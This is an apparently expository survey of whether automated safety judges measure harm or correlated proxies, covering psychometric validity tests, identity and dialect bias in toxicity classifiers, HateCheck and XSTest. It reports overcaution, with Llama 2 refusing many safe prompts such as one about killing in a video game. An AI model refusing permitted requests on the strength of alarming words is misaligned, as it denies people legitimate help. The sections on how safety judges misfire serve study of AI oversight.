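# Discriminant validity of automated safety judges: do they measure harm or something correlated with it?

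## What discriminant validity means for a safety judge

A safety judge is any automated procedure that labels or scores a request to an AI system, or the system's response, as harmful or harmless. In psychological testing, a measure has discriminant validity when its results differ from those of measures of other properties, including properties that usually occur together with the intended one. For a safety judge, the question is whether its verdicts depend on harm or on something that tends to accompany harm, such as alarming vocabulary, a hostile tone, or the AI system answering instead of refusing.

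In testing, the construct is the property a measure is meant to capture, here harmfulness under a stated definition. A proxy is a different feature that tends to occur with the construct. On ordinary material, the proxy and harm mostly occur together, so a judge that reacts only to the proxy will usually give the right verdict. It gives the wrong verdict when only one is present, for example when a nurse asks about the lethal dose of a drug or a calm, courteous answer explains how to hurt someone.

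### Kinds of judge and their uses

The simplest safety judge is a word list, which flags any text that contains a listed term. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a probability of harm. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label requests or responses, usually for use as a filter. The last common kind is a general-purpose language model prompted with the text, a definition of harm or a scoring rubric, and an instruction to return a verdict. A word list relies on a proxy for harm by design, but the other judges can come to rely on one without anyone noticing, because training reinforces any feature that separates the labelled examples, even if it is unrelated to harm.

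Developers use these judges in three ways. The first is as filters, which block requests to a model or responses from it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) gives an example of a filter going wrong. The study used GPT-5.5 to grade AI answers to clinical conversations, and OpenAI's moderation filter rejected every baseline grading call, although the calls asked only for an assessment of medical advice. Shorter grading prompts in the same study passed, and Afrasyab switched to another grader for the baseline. The cause of the rejections is unknown, but harmful content is an unlikely explanation.

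In benchmark scoring, judges score thousands of responses to produce a paper's reported results, such as the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a test attack is judged to have obtained a harmful answer. In training, a judge's score becomes part of the reward. Relying on proxies does the most damage in training because it pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including responses where the proxy doesn't match actual harm.

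### Reliability, agreement with people, and validity

Evaluators usually defend a judge by showing that it is reliable or that it agrees with human labels. A judge is reliable if its verdicts stay consistent across repeated runs or match those of a similar judge. Neither property is the same as validity, which is the degree to which the verdicts reflect the construct.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, but the methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Agreement between two language models that read the same response under the same rubric is close to the reliability end, because their methods are similar and they can agree by making the same mistake.

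In Afrasyab's study, automated judges agreed with one another much more than they agreed with physicians. Four judges from four providers assessed whether 200 medical answers responded properly to missing information, and their agreement with one another reached a kappa of 0.65 (kappa is agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum). On a subsample of 50 answers, their agreement with a consensus of three physicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.43. The judges credited 66 to 84 percent of the answers with appropriate uncertainty, while the stricter of the two independent clinicians credited 52 percent. The exact figures deserve little weight because the human sample is small and the consensus included the author. It is clearer that the judges shared a tendency to credit too many answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human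 ratings as its main criterion for a similar reason, which is that model judges might share biases with the models they rate.

Some reliability statistics do not describe the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists and computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free labels. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.72 percent, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends that evaluators report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4 percent of the checklist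 items that an answer lacked and rejected 0.1 percent of those it contained, a difference that the coefficient does not reflect.

Agreement with human labels is better evidence than agreement with another language model, because a person differs more from a language model than a second language model does. Three statistics are commonly used to measure it. Precision is the share of items judged harmful that are in fact harmful. Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is the agreement expected if two labellers each assigned labels at random but at their own usual rates. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

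Kappa is popular because percentage agreement overstates a judge's reliability when one label dominates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges that labelled nearly everything "safe" had high raw agreement but no meaningful reliability. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of responses to users who show signs of psychosis, chose kappa for the same reason. Its three judges averaged a kappa of 0.66 against a human consensus, but values for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Kappa can also drop sharply when one label is very common, even if the labellers rarely disagree, so Afrasyab reports a second coefficient alongside it.

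*Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in models that write out their reasoning, validated its judges in a typical way. Two language-model judges and three people rated a balanced sample of 80 examples. Kappa between judges and people was 0.71 for the reasoning and 0.74 for the final responses, and the study concluded that the judges were a reliable stand-in for human safety judgements. The agreement supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show which feature of the text produced it. Unless someone selects for them, a sample of 80 will include few examples where harm occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or where those features occur without harm.

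*SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of compliance with research-integrity norms, compared its two judges with human labelers as well as with each other. The judges agreed on 96.3 percent of 20,548 evaluations, with a kappa of 0.942. People then labeled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. Agreement between the judges and the people was lowest for the covert framing, where the wording is presumably least revealing. The people also agreed least with one another on that framing, so the drop is not entirely due to the judges.

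The quality of human labels also varies with what is being labelled. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of psychologically informed refusals, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.85 on whether a response was a refusal, but 0.20 on whether it had a sound psychological grounding. The model judges also matched people well on refusal and less well on grounding. Refusal is much easier to recognise than the merit of the content, which helps explain why it is a tempting proxy.

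### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske observed that any test score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method used to measure it. Two scores can therefore correlate because the traits are related or because the method is the same. The second is called a method effect. The oldest known example is the halo effect in ratings of people. In a 1920 study, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality, which is implausibly high for the traits themselves.

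To separate the two sources, Campbell and Fiske asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to set out all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They then proposed four requirements:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to justify going on. This is convergent validity.
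2. Those correlations should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should look the same whichever methods produced it.

Requirements 2 to 4 concern discriminant validity. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) restate the requirements in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* and list a fifth as a corollary, that the average correlation among traits should be about equally high within each method.

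Most of the published measures that Campbell and Fiske collected did badly. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and took a word-association test of the same traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, while the peer rating and the test of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The children's ratings evidently reflected a general opinion of each classmate rather than four separate traits. Anyone who saw only the peer ratings could have wrongly concluded that the traits themselves were closely related.

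The matrix below applies the scheme to a safety judge, using numbers invented for illustration. The traits are harm and refusal, and the methods are a language-model judge and a human rater. Refusal is scored as non-refusal so that all the correlations are positive. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Judge: harm | Judge: non-refusal | Human: harm | Human: non-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
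| Judge: harm | (0.95) | | | |
| Judge: non-refusal | 0.85 | (0.95) | | |
| Human: harm | 0.60 | 0.45 | (0.75) | |
| Human: non-refusal | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 | (0.90) |

The judge's harm score correlates 0.60 with the human harm rating. That is respectable convergent validity, and someone who saw only this figure might well call the judge validated. The 0.60 also exceeds the correlations between different traits across different methods (0.50 and 0.45), so requirement 2 holds. But requirement 3 fails, because the judge's harm score correlates more strongly with the judge's own refusal score (0.85) than with the human harm rating. The judge's harm score shares 72 percent of its variance (the square of the correlation) with its refusal score and 36 percent with the human harm rating.

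Requirement 4 can't be tested here, because two traits give only one correlation per block, which leaves no pattern to compare. The corollary in Marsh and colleagues does apply. Harm and non-refusal correlate at 0.85 for the judge and 0.55 for the human rater, and a gap that large points to a method effect in at least one of them.

Campbell and Fiske thought that failures of requirement 3 were typical of research on individual differences, and they did not propose discarding every measure that failed. They hoped for what they called relative validity, some variance specific to the trait beyond what the method contributes. They also held that the line between trait and method depends on the purpose of the measure. Someone studying over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, wants a judge that responds to refusal, but that response contaminates a measure of harm.

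### Correcting for measurement error

Before anyone blames the judge for the 0.85, there is a possible excuse to examine. Random error in either of two measures lowers the correlation between them, and people are noisier raters of harm than a language model is. Noise in the human ratings could by itself have pushed the 0.60 down. The usual remedy divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

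corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

In the invented matrix, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two harm measures from 0.60 to 0.60 / √(0.95 × 0.75), or about 0.71. The judge's correlation between harm and non-refusal rises from 0.85 to about 0.89, and the human one from 0.55 to about 0.67. The judge still fails after this correction, but the result depends on the assumed reliabilities. If the human harm ratings had a reliability of 0.47 instead of 0.75, the corrected correlation between the two harm measures would also reach 0.89, the human correlation between harm and non-refusal would rise to about 0.85, and the case against the judge would mostly disappear. If human annotators disagree as much as those in *PsychoSafe* did on psychological grounding, reliability this low is a real possibility, and a validation that omits the reliability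 of its human labels cannot rule it out.

Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, point out that the formula assumes independent measurement errors and can return impossible values above 1. A judge that scores harm and refusal in a single reply probably violates the independence assumption, since one misreading will distort both scores. The correction also depends on how reliability is estimated. Rerunning a judge with the same prompt measures how much its verdicts vary but misses any mistake it makes every time. An internal-consistency coefficient depends partly on the make-up of the response set, so Zhu's error-free labels, with a coefficient of 0.52, would receive a large correction for errors they do not contain.

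### Why the correlation should not be zero

A good judge's harm scores should correlate negatively with refusal. A refusal ordinarily withholds the content that would have done the damage, so harmful responses are concentrated among non-refusals, and even a perfect measure of harm would show this correlation.

Rönkkö and Cho say that two measures of distinct constructs have discriminant validity if the absolute value of their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough for people to regard them as measuring distinct things. They reject zero as a threshold because it would limit the idea to the rare case of unrelated constructs, and they decline to set any other cutoff. Their definition allows discriminant validity to be a matter of degree, but their review of three management and psychology journals found no study that treated it that way.

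A sensible benchmark for a safety judge is the true correlation between harm and refusal in the responses it scores, as far as careful human rating can establish it. If the judge's harm scores correlate with refusal much more strongly than that, this suggests that refusal itself is affecting the scores. Because the true correlation depends on the responses, a correlation of 0.85 might be alarming in one data set and correct in another.

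For studies of related traits, Campbell and Fiske advised including in the matrix a trait that ought to be independent of the others, because a correlation with it can hardly be anything but a method effect. For a safety judge, that trait might be spelling quality. They also advised choosing hard comparisons over easy ones. Researchers could probably distinguish social poise from aesthetic interests, they wrote, but should also distinguish it from leadership. Separating harm from spelling is an easy test for a judge, which must also separate harm from refusal, tone and frightening words. No finite set of comparisons can prove that a judge measures harm alone, since it may still fail to separate harm from a trait that nobody thought to include.

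### How a proxy can look excellent

The composition of the test set can hide a complete lack of discrimination. Suppose a model produces 1,000 responses, of which 700 are refusals, all harmless. Of the 300 non-refusals, 270 are harmful and 30 are harmless. Now take a rule that labels every non-refusal harmful, regardless of content.

The rule correctly labels the 700 refusals and the 270 harmful answers but mislabels the 30 harmless ones, which gives an accuracy of 97 percent. It labels 30 percent of the responses harmful, while 27 percent are, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.27 + 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.592. Kappa is then (0.97 − 0.592) / (1 − 0.592), or about 0.93, which would be an excellent result in most validation studies. But the rule labels all 300 non-refusals harmful, so it cannot tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. Its accuracy on those 300 is 90 percent only because 90 percent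 of them are harmful.

A second hypothetical judge reads the content, classifies every refusal correctly, and classifies 90 percent of both the harmful and the harmless non-refusals correctly. Its accuracy on the same 1,000 responses is also 97 percent. Both judges are then tested on 1,000 new responses, none of them refusals, of which 300 are harmful.

| Illustrative figures | Refusal rule, first set | Content judge, first set | Refusal rule, non-refusals only | Content judge, non-refusals only |
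|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% | 30% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 99% | 30% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On the first set, the rule that ignores content ties on accuracy and scores slightly higher on kappa and AUROC. On the second set, its accuracy falls to 30 percent, and it labels all 700 harmless answers harmful (false positives). Kappa corrects for unequal label frequencies and AUROC is insensitive to them, but neither can reliably distinguish a judge that detects harm from one that detects a proxy when the two nearly coincide in the test set.

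The error would also distort comparisons between models. If the two sets came from different models, the true rates of harmful responses would be nearly the same, at 27 and 30 percent, but the refusal rule would give rates of 30 and 100 percent. A model that answers freely and mostly harmlessly would appear far more harmful than one that refuses most requests.

### Holding the proxy fixed

Partial correlation offers a way to check how much a judge adds beyond a suspected proxy. It is the correlation that remains between two variables after one removes from each the part that a straight-line relation with a third variable predicts. With J for the judge's score, H for harm and P for the proxy:

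r(J,H given P) = (r(J,H) − r(J,P) × r(P,H)) / √((1 − r(J,P)²) × (1 − r(P,H)²))

Suppose the judge correlates 0.72 with harm and 0.90 with the proxy, and the proxy correlates 0.80 with harm. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.72 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0, so the judge's correlation with harm is fully accounted for by the proxy. Once the proxy is known, the judge's score does not improve a linear prediction of harm. If the judge correlated 0.85 with harm and the other two values stayed the same, the partial correlation would be about 0.50, and the judge's score would improve the prediction considerably.

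The same calculation makes the judge in the invented matrix look less bad. Its harm score correlated more with its own refusal score than with human harm ratings, a clear failure of requirement 3. But after controlling for human-rated non-refusal as the proxy, its harm score still has a partial correlation of about 0.45 with human harm ratings. So the score mixes harm with refusal to a worrying extent, but it also partly measures harm independently of refusal.

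Measurement error in the proxy can make a judge look better than it is. If the researcher's measure of the proxy has a reliability of 0.80 in the earlier case where the partial correlation was zero, the judge's observed correlation with the proxy drops to about 0.80 and the proxy's correlation with harm drops to about 0.72. The partial correlation is then about 0.35, even though the judge's scores contain no information about harm beyond the proxy. When the judge is identical to the proxy, as with the refusal rule, the formula divides zero by zero, and the researcher can only examine the non-refusals separately.

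Partial correlation also requires cases in which harm and the proxy disagree, and ordinary samples may contain very few. The first set of 1,000 responses had 30. Researchers can create such cases by editing a response to change only the proxy or only the harm, then check whether the verdict changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested language-model judges with such edits and concluded that high agreement among judges is not evidence of a valid evaluation.

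## Toxicity classifiers that reacted to identity words and dialect

Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity, is the earliest well-documented case of a safety judge that reacted to a proxy for harm. Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, built it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. Publishers used it to moderate discussions, and researchers used it to measure toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 223 papers that used it and another 18 that critiqued it. Of the 223, 61 used it to score text in tests of language models, and 29 used it to filter toxic text out of training data.

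Perspective's classifier was trained on ratings from crowd workers, who read comments without information about the author and rated them from "not toxic" to "very toxic". A toxic comment was one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might make someone leave the discussion. Toxicity in this sense is narrower and more subjective than harm in general, but we can still ask whether the classifier measures it or something correlated with it.

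### How words for groups became signs of toxicity

Jigsaw's own staff gave the first detailed account of this problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

The cause was in the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of comments overall. If 9.6 percent of all comments were toxic, as in the test set drawn from the same source, the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58 percent. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports a direct count for this data set, in which 57.4 percent of 868 such comments were labelled toxic. A classifier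 that flagged every comment containing the word would therefore be right more often than not, and the data contained too few harmless uses to correct it.

The imbalance affected only some identity words. "Queer" was five times as frequent in toxic comments as in comments overall and "homosexual" four times, but "atheist" and "feminist" were no more frequent in toxic comments than elsewhere.

### Template sentences and rebalanced training data

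A test set drawn from the same comments has the same imbalance, so a classifier can score well on it by treating identity terms as signs of toxicity. Dixon and colleagues instead wrote template sentences and inserted about 50 identity terms into each. Harmless templates included "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and toxic ones included "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 sentences. Half of the sentences containing each term were toxic, so the terms could not help predict toxicity.

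To repair the classifier, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms harmlessly. For each term, they added enough to bring the share of toxic examples down to the average for the whole data set. They did this separately for each range of comment length, because toxic comments tend to be short. To test whether extra data of any kind would help, they also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages added.

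Their main measure of bias is the sum over all terms of |FPR − FPRₜ|, where FPR is the false positive rate across all template sentences and FPRₜ is the rate among sentences containing term t. A second measure does the same for false negatives, which are toxic sentences that the classifier passes as harmless. Both measures would be zero if the classifier had the same false positive and false negative rates for every term.

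| | Original | Random passages added | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUROC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Differences in false positive rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences in false negative rate | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

Rebalancing reduced the differences in false positive rate by 29 percent, while random passages did not reduce them. The original and rebalanced models performed almost equally well on ordinary comments, so the ordinary test set alone would have given no reason to suspect the original model or prefer the rebalanced one.

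### Three measures that separate the errors

Error rates depend on the cutoff score for flagging a comment, and users of Perspective chose their own. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures that need no cutoff. Each is an AUROC, and they differ in which toxic and harmless comments they compare. In the measures' names, "positive" means labelled toxic, and "background" means comments that do not mention the group in question.

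| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Error that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | Confusing toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Do not mention the group | Mention the group | Scoring harmless comments about the group too high, which leads to false positives |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | Mention the group | Do not mention the group | Scoring toxic comments about the group too low, which leads to false negatives |

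Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to Perspective's first toxicity model, using the template sentences. For "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC 1.0, but the BPSN AUC was 0.43. Among sentences containing the word, the model almost always scored toxic ones above harmless ones. But a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. The word had raised the scores of both harmless and toxic sentences, so a test limited to sentences containing the word would have found almost nothing wrong.

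By the sixth version of the model, which Jigsaw trained on rebalanced data, the BPSN AUC had risen from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". Smaller shifts in scores remained that did not change the ranking of toxic and harmless sentences. Borkan and colleagues measured these with the average equality gap, which is 0 when a group's scores are in line with the rest and 0.5 when they are entirely higher. For harmless sentences containing "black", the gap rose from 0.26 to 0.32.

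They then collected 1.8 million real comments and had crowd workers label 450,000 of them for the identities mentioned. Both models showed more bias on these comments than on the templates. Rebalancing had reduced bias in short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the new data, but had changed little overall. Even in short comments, results did not improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples, such as black and Asian people.

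### The objection that the comments really differ

Raters found 28.4 percent of the real comments that mentioned homosexuality to be toxic, compared with 8.0 percent of all comments. People abuse gay people online, so an accurate classifier would flag such comments more often than average. A difference in flagging rates between groups is therefore weak evidence of bias.

Matched templates address this objection by changing only the identity word. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. Differences in what the writers were doing cannot explain these ratings. Given the 58 percent figure for Wikipedia, a classifier could reasonably use the word "gay" as evidence when a comment is ambiguous, but neither of these sentences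 is ambiguous.

Template sentences are much less varied than real discussion of identity, and Borkan and colleagues regarded theirs as suited to finding large effects tied to particular words. For real comments, the cross-group AUCs compare comments by label, so they do not penalise a group merely for attracting more abuse, though this protection is partial and depends on how accurate the labels are.

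### Dialect, and labels that carry the proxy

African American English is a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked whether crowd workers were treating the dialect itself as offensive. They used the vocabulary of each tweet in two widely used labelled collections, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000, to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability correlated 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. Almost all of the correlations changed little when tweets containing any one word were left out, so those correlations did not depend on a single slur or swear word.

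Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly labelled 46.3 percent of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. For the classifier trained on the larger collection, the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0 and 4.5 percent.

Accuracy did not reveal this problem, because on the smaller collection it was higher for African American English (94.3 percent) than for white-aligned English (87.5 percent). A 5.7 percent error rate with such a high false positive rate implies that at least 87 percent of the African American English tweets were labeled offensive. Always guessing "offensive" would therefore have matched nearly all the labels, much as a rule that flags every non-refusal can be right in nearly every case.

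Among tweets that had not been selected for offensiveness, the classifiers were also about twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. In a separate set of tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, they were 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans "offensive". *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports a similar result with classifiers trained on five Twitter data sets.

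None of this shows that the labels were wrong. Sap and colleagues assume in a footnote that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms around profanity. The objection that toxicity may really differ between dialects therefore also applies to their comparison of false positive rates, because the disputed labels determine what counts as a false positive.

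Their experiment on annotators is better evidence. Separate groups of crowd workers rated 1,351 tweets from the two collections. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and the third was told the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5 percent of ratings. That share fell to 33.1 percent among workers shown the dialect and 30.1 percent among those told the likely race. Workers found the tweets personally offensive in 26.9 percent of ratings when they saw only the text and 18.0 percent when they were told the likely race. The smaller drop among workers shown the dialect was not statistically significant.

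The tweets were the same in every condition, so differences in content cannot explain the change. It is less clear how much of the change was a correction. The instructions included a strong hint that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Sap and colleagues also note that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about three quarters were white. The experiment does establish that labels changed when workers received information that the original annotators lacked.

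This is a serious problem for validating a judge against people, because a classifier that agreed perfectly with the crowd would still penalise the dialect. The annotators share the error, so adding more annotators of the same kind or correcting for unreliability would not remove it.

The evidence on Perspective's reaction to dialect is mixed. Sap and colleagues show that it scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95 percent toxicity and "I saw him yesterday" at 6 percent, although speakers of African American English understand the first as harmless. In the two labelled collections, which contain unusually large amounts of offensive language, its scores correlated 0.31 and 0.45 with the dialect. In tweets not selected for offensiveness, its scores correlated 0.06 with the dialect and 0.04 with African American authorship. Both of these correlations are statistically significant in samples of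 100,000, but they are small.

### HateCheck

Template tests of identity terms vary one suspected proxy for harm. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to many other proxies. They defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate about what moderation systems get wrong, then used the interviews and earlier research to derive 29 functional tests. Each test is a set of short texts that checks one ability of a classifier.

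Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and misspelled abuse. The other eleven contain what Röttger and colleagues call contrastive non-hate, which resembles hateful text in wording but not in meaning, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Some of these texts use slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, some negate a hateful statement, and some are counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hate to condemn it. Five trained annotators checked every text, with near-perfect agreement, and the final suite has 3,728 texts. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

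They tested four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model, which they had fine-tuned on the tweet collections Sap and colleagues examined. The other two were commercial: Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity, and SiftNinja, a moderation product from Two Hat.

| Percentage classified correctly | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
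|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All non-hateful texts | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Neutral statements naming a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statements naming a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech quoting hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
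| Non-hateful profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Perspective had the best overall accuracy, at 76.6 percent, but labelling every text hateful would have scored 69 percent. Its near-perfect result on profanity shows that it did not simply flag every rude word. Its accuracy was between 79.6 and 80.8 percent for each of the seven groups named, so by December 2020 this score no longer showed large differences between identity terms. Yet it flagged 96 percent of sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". It apparently responded to a group's name near violent or insulting words and missed the negation that reverses the meaning.

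SiftNinja's high scores on non-hateful texts mean little, because it also failed to flag 91 percent of the hateful texts. Slurs were an exception. It flagged half of the hateful texts that used them and more than 80 percent of the reclaimed uses, so even this permissive classifier reacted to particular words.

Passing HateCheck is less informative than failing it because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, a good result shows only that a classifier lacks the weaknesses tested. The test texts are also in English, average about nine words, and have no surrounding conversation.

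### Whether current judges still show these effects

Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many of its users will turn to language models. Recent tests suggest that identity and dialect still affect these models' judgments, although their broader training might be expected to help with negation and context.

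*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared how often four commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, flagged comments about different groups. The gaps were largest for sexual orientation, and OpenAI's service had the largest overall. But the comments were real ones from Jigsaw's data, in which abuse is unevenly spread, so the gaps may partly reflect real differences in abuse. A second measure, which accounts for how favourably a comment portrays the group, reduces this problem but does not remove it. Google's service and a baseline that assigned labels at random both had almost no gap, so equal treatment on this measure does not show that a judge detects harm.

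Language models used as toxicity judges can also give different scores for different demographic groups. *When to Invoke* (2026) gives an example in which a model's scores were 0.88, 0.69 and 0.78 for different groups.

Automated systems still struggle with reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective on reclaimed and derogatory uses of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned labelled the texts, which addresses the weakness that Sap and colleagues found in crowd labels. No system agreed reliably with the community labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The systems built for moderation performed about as well as the general-purpose models. The study also concludes that definitions written into a prompt cannot supply the contextual judgement needed, which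 suggests that a better rubric may not fix a language-model judge. However, three slurs are a narrow sample, and the results provide little evidence about how the same systems treat ordinary identity words.

The nearest equivalent of a matched template for dialect is a pair of texts with the same content in two varieties of English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to test reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Reward models score general quality, not only safety, but their scores shape the language model's behaviour in the same way as a safety judge's. They were 4 percent less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for African American English than for white mainstream English, and they often gave the African American English version the lower score. They also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream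 English when the user had written in African American English.

Testing a judge with text that names groups may miss bias against a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes of African Americans when the text mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it.

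## Requests that look dangerous but are harmless

HateCheck used harmless sentences that resembled hateful ones to test what toxicity classifiers were reacting to. The same approach works for judges that screen requests to an AI system, where the most obvious proxy for harm is alarming vocabulary. A programmer who wants to kill a Python process will use the same verb that someone planning a murder may use, so a judge that has learned to treat such words as sufficient evidence of harm will flag the programmer's request too.

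### The paired test

A paired test matches each harmful request with a harmless one that contains the same alarming words. A rule that looks only for those words gives both requests the same verdict, so it gets exactly one request in each pair wrong and its accuracy is 50 percent, however carefully the word list was chosen.

An ordinary test set can hide this weakness. Suppose a rule flags any request that contains a listed word, and 90 of 100 harmful requests contain one. So do 5 of 100 ordinary requests about recipes, spreadsheets and so on, and 90 of 100 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones. The table includes F1, a common summary score for guard models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of harmful requests that the judge flags.

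| Illustrative figures | Harmful and ordinary requests | Harmful and matched requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 5 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 50% |
| Precision | 95% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Both columns use the same rule and differ only in which harmless requests they include. F1 is a poor way to detect that the rule cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones at all, because it is still 0.64 when that happens, and flagging every request would raise it to 0.67.

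### XSTest and OR-Bench

In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues applied the paired test to requests. They wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types. Some prompts use a dangerous word in another sense ("kill time"), aim it at a safe target (weeds in a garden) or place it in a safe context (a video game). Others ask for definitions or historical facts, mention discrimination in a nonsensical way, or ask for private details of public or fictional figures. The team then minimally edited these 250 prompts to create 200 clearly unsafe contrasts. In the discrimination and privacy types, each unsafe prompt is the contrast for two safe ones.

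XSTest measured whether chat models refused prompts. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request), fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model was too sensitive to particular words. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during safety training, but they could not check because Meta had not published the training data.

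A model may refuse a request without having misjudged it. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 XSTest prompts with safe contexts, although it mostly recognised the context. For example, when asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, it declined to explain how to do so in video games or in real life. A judge that only classifies requests does not also decide whether to answer them, so its errors on XSTest are easier to interpret.

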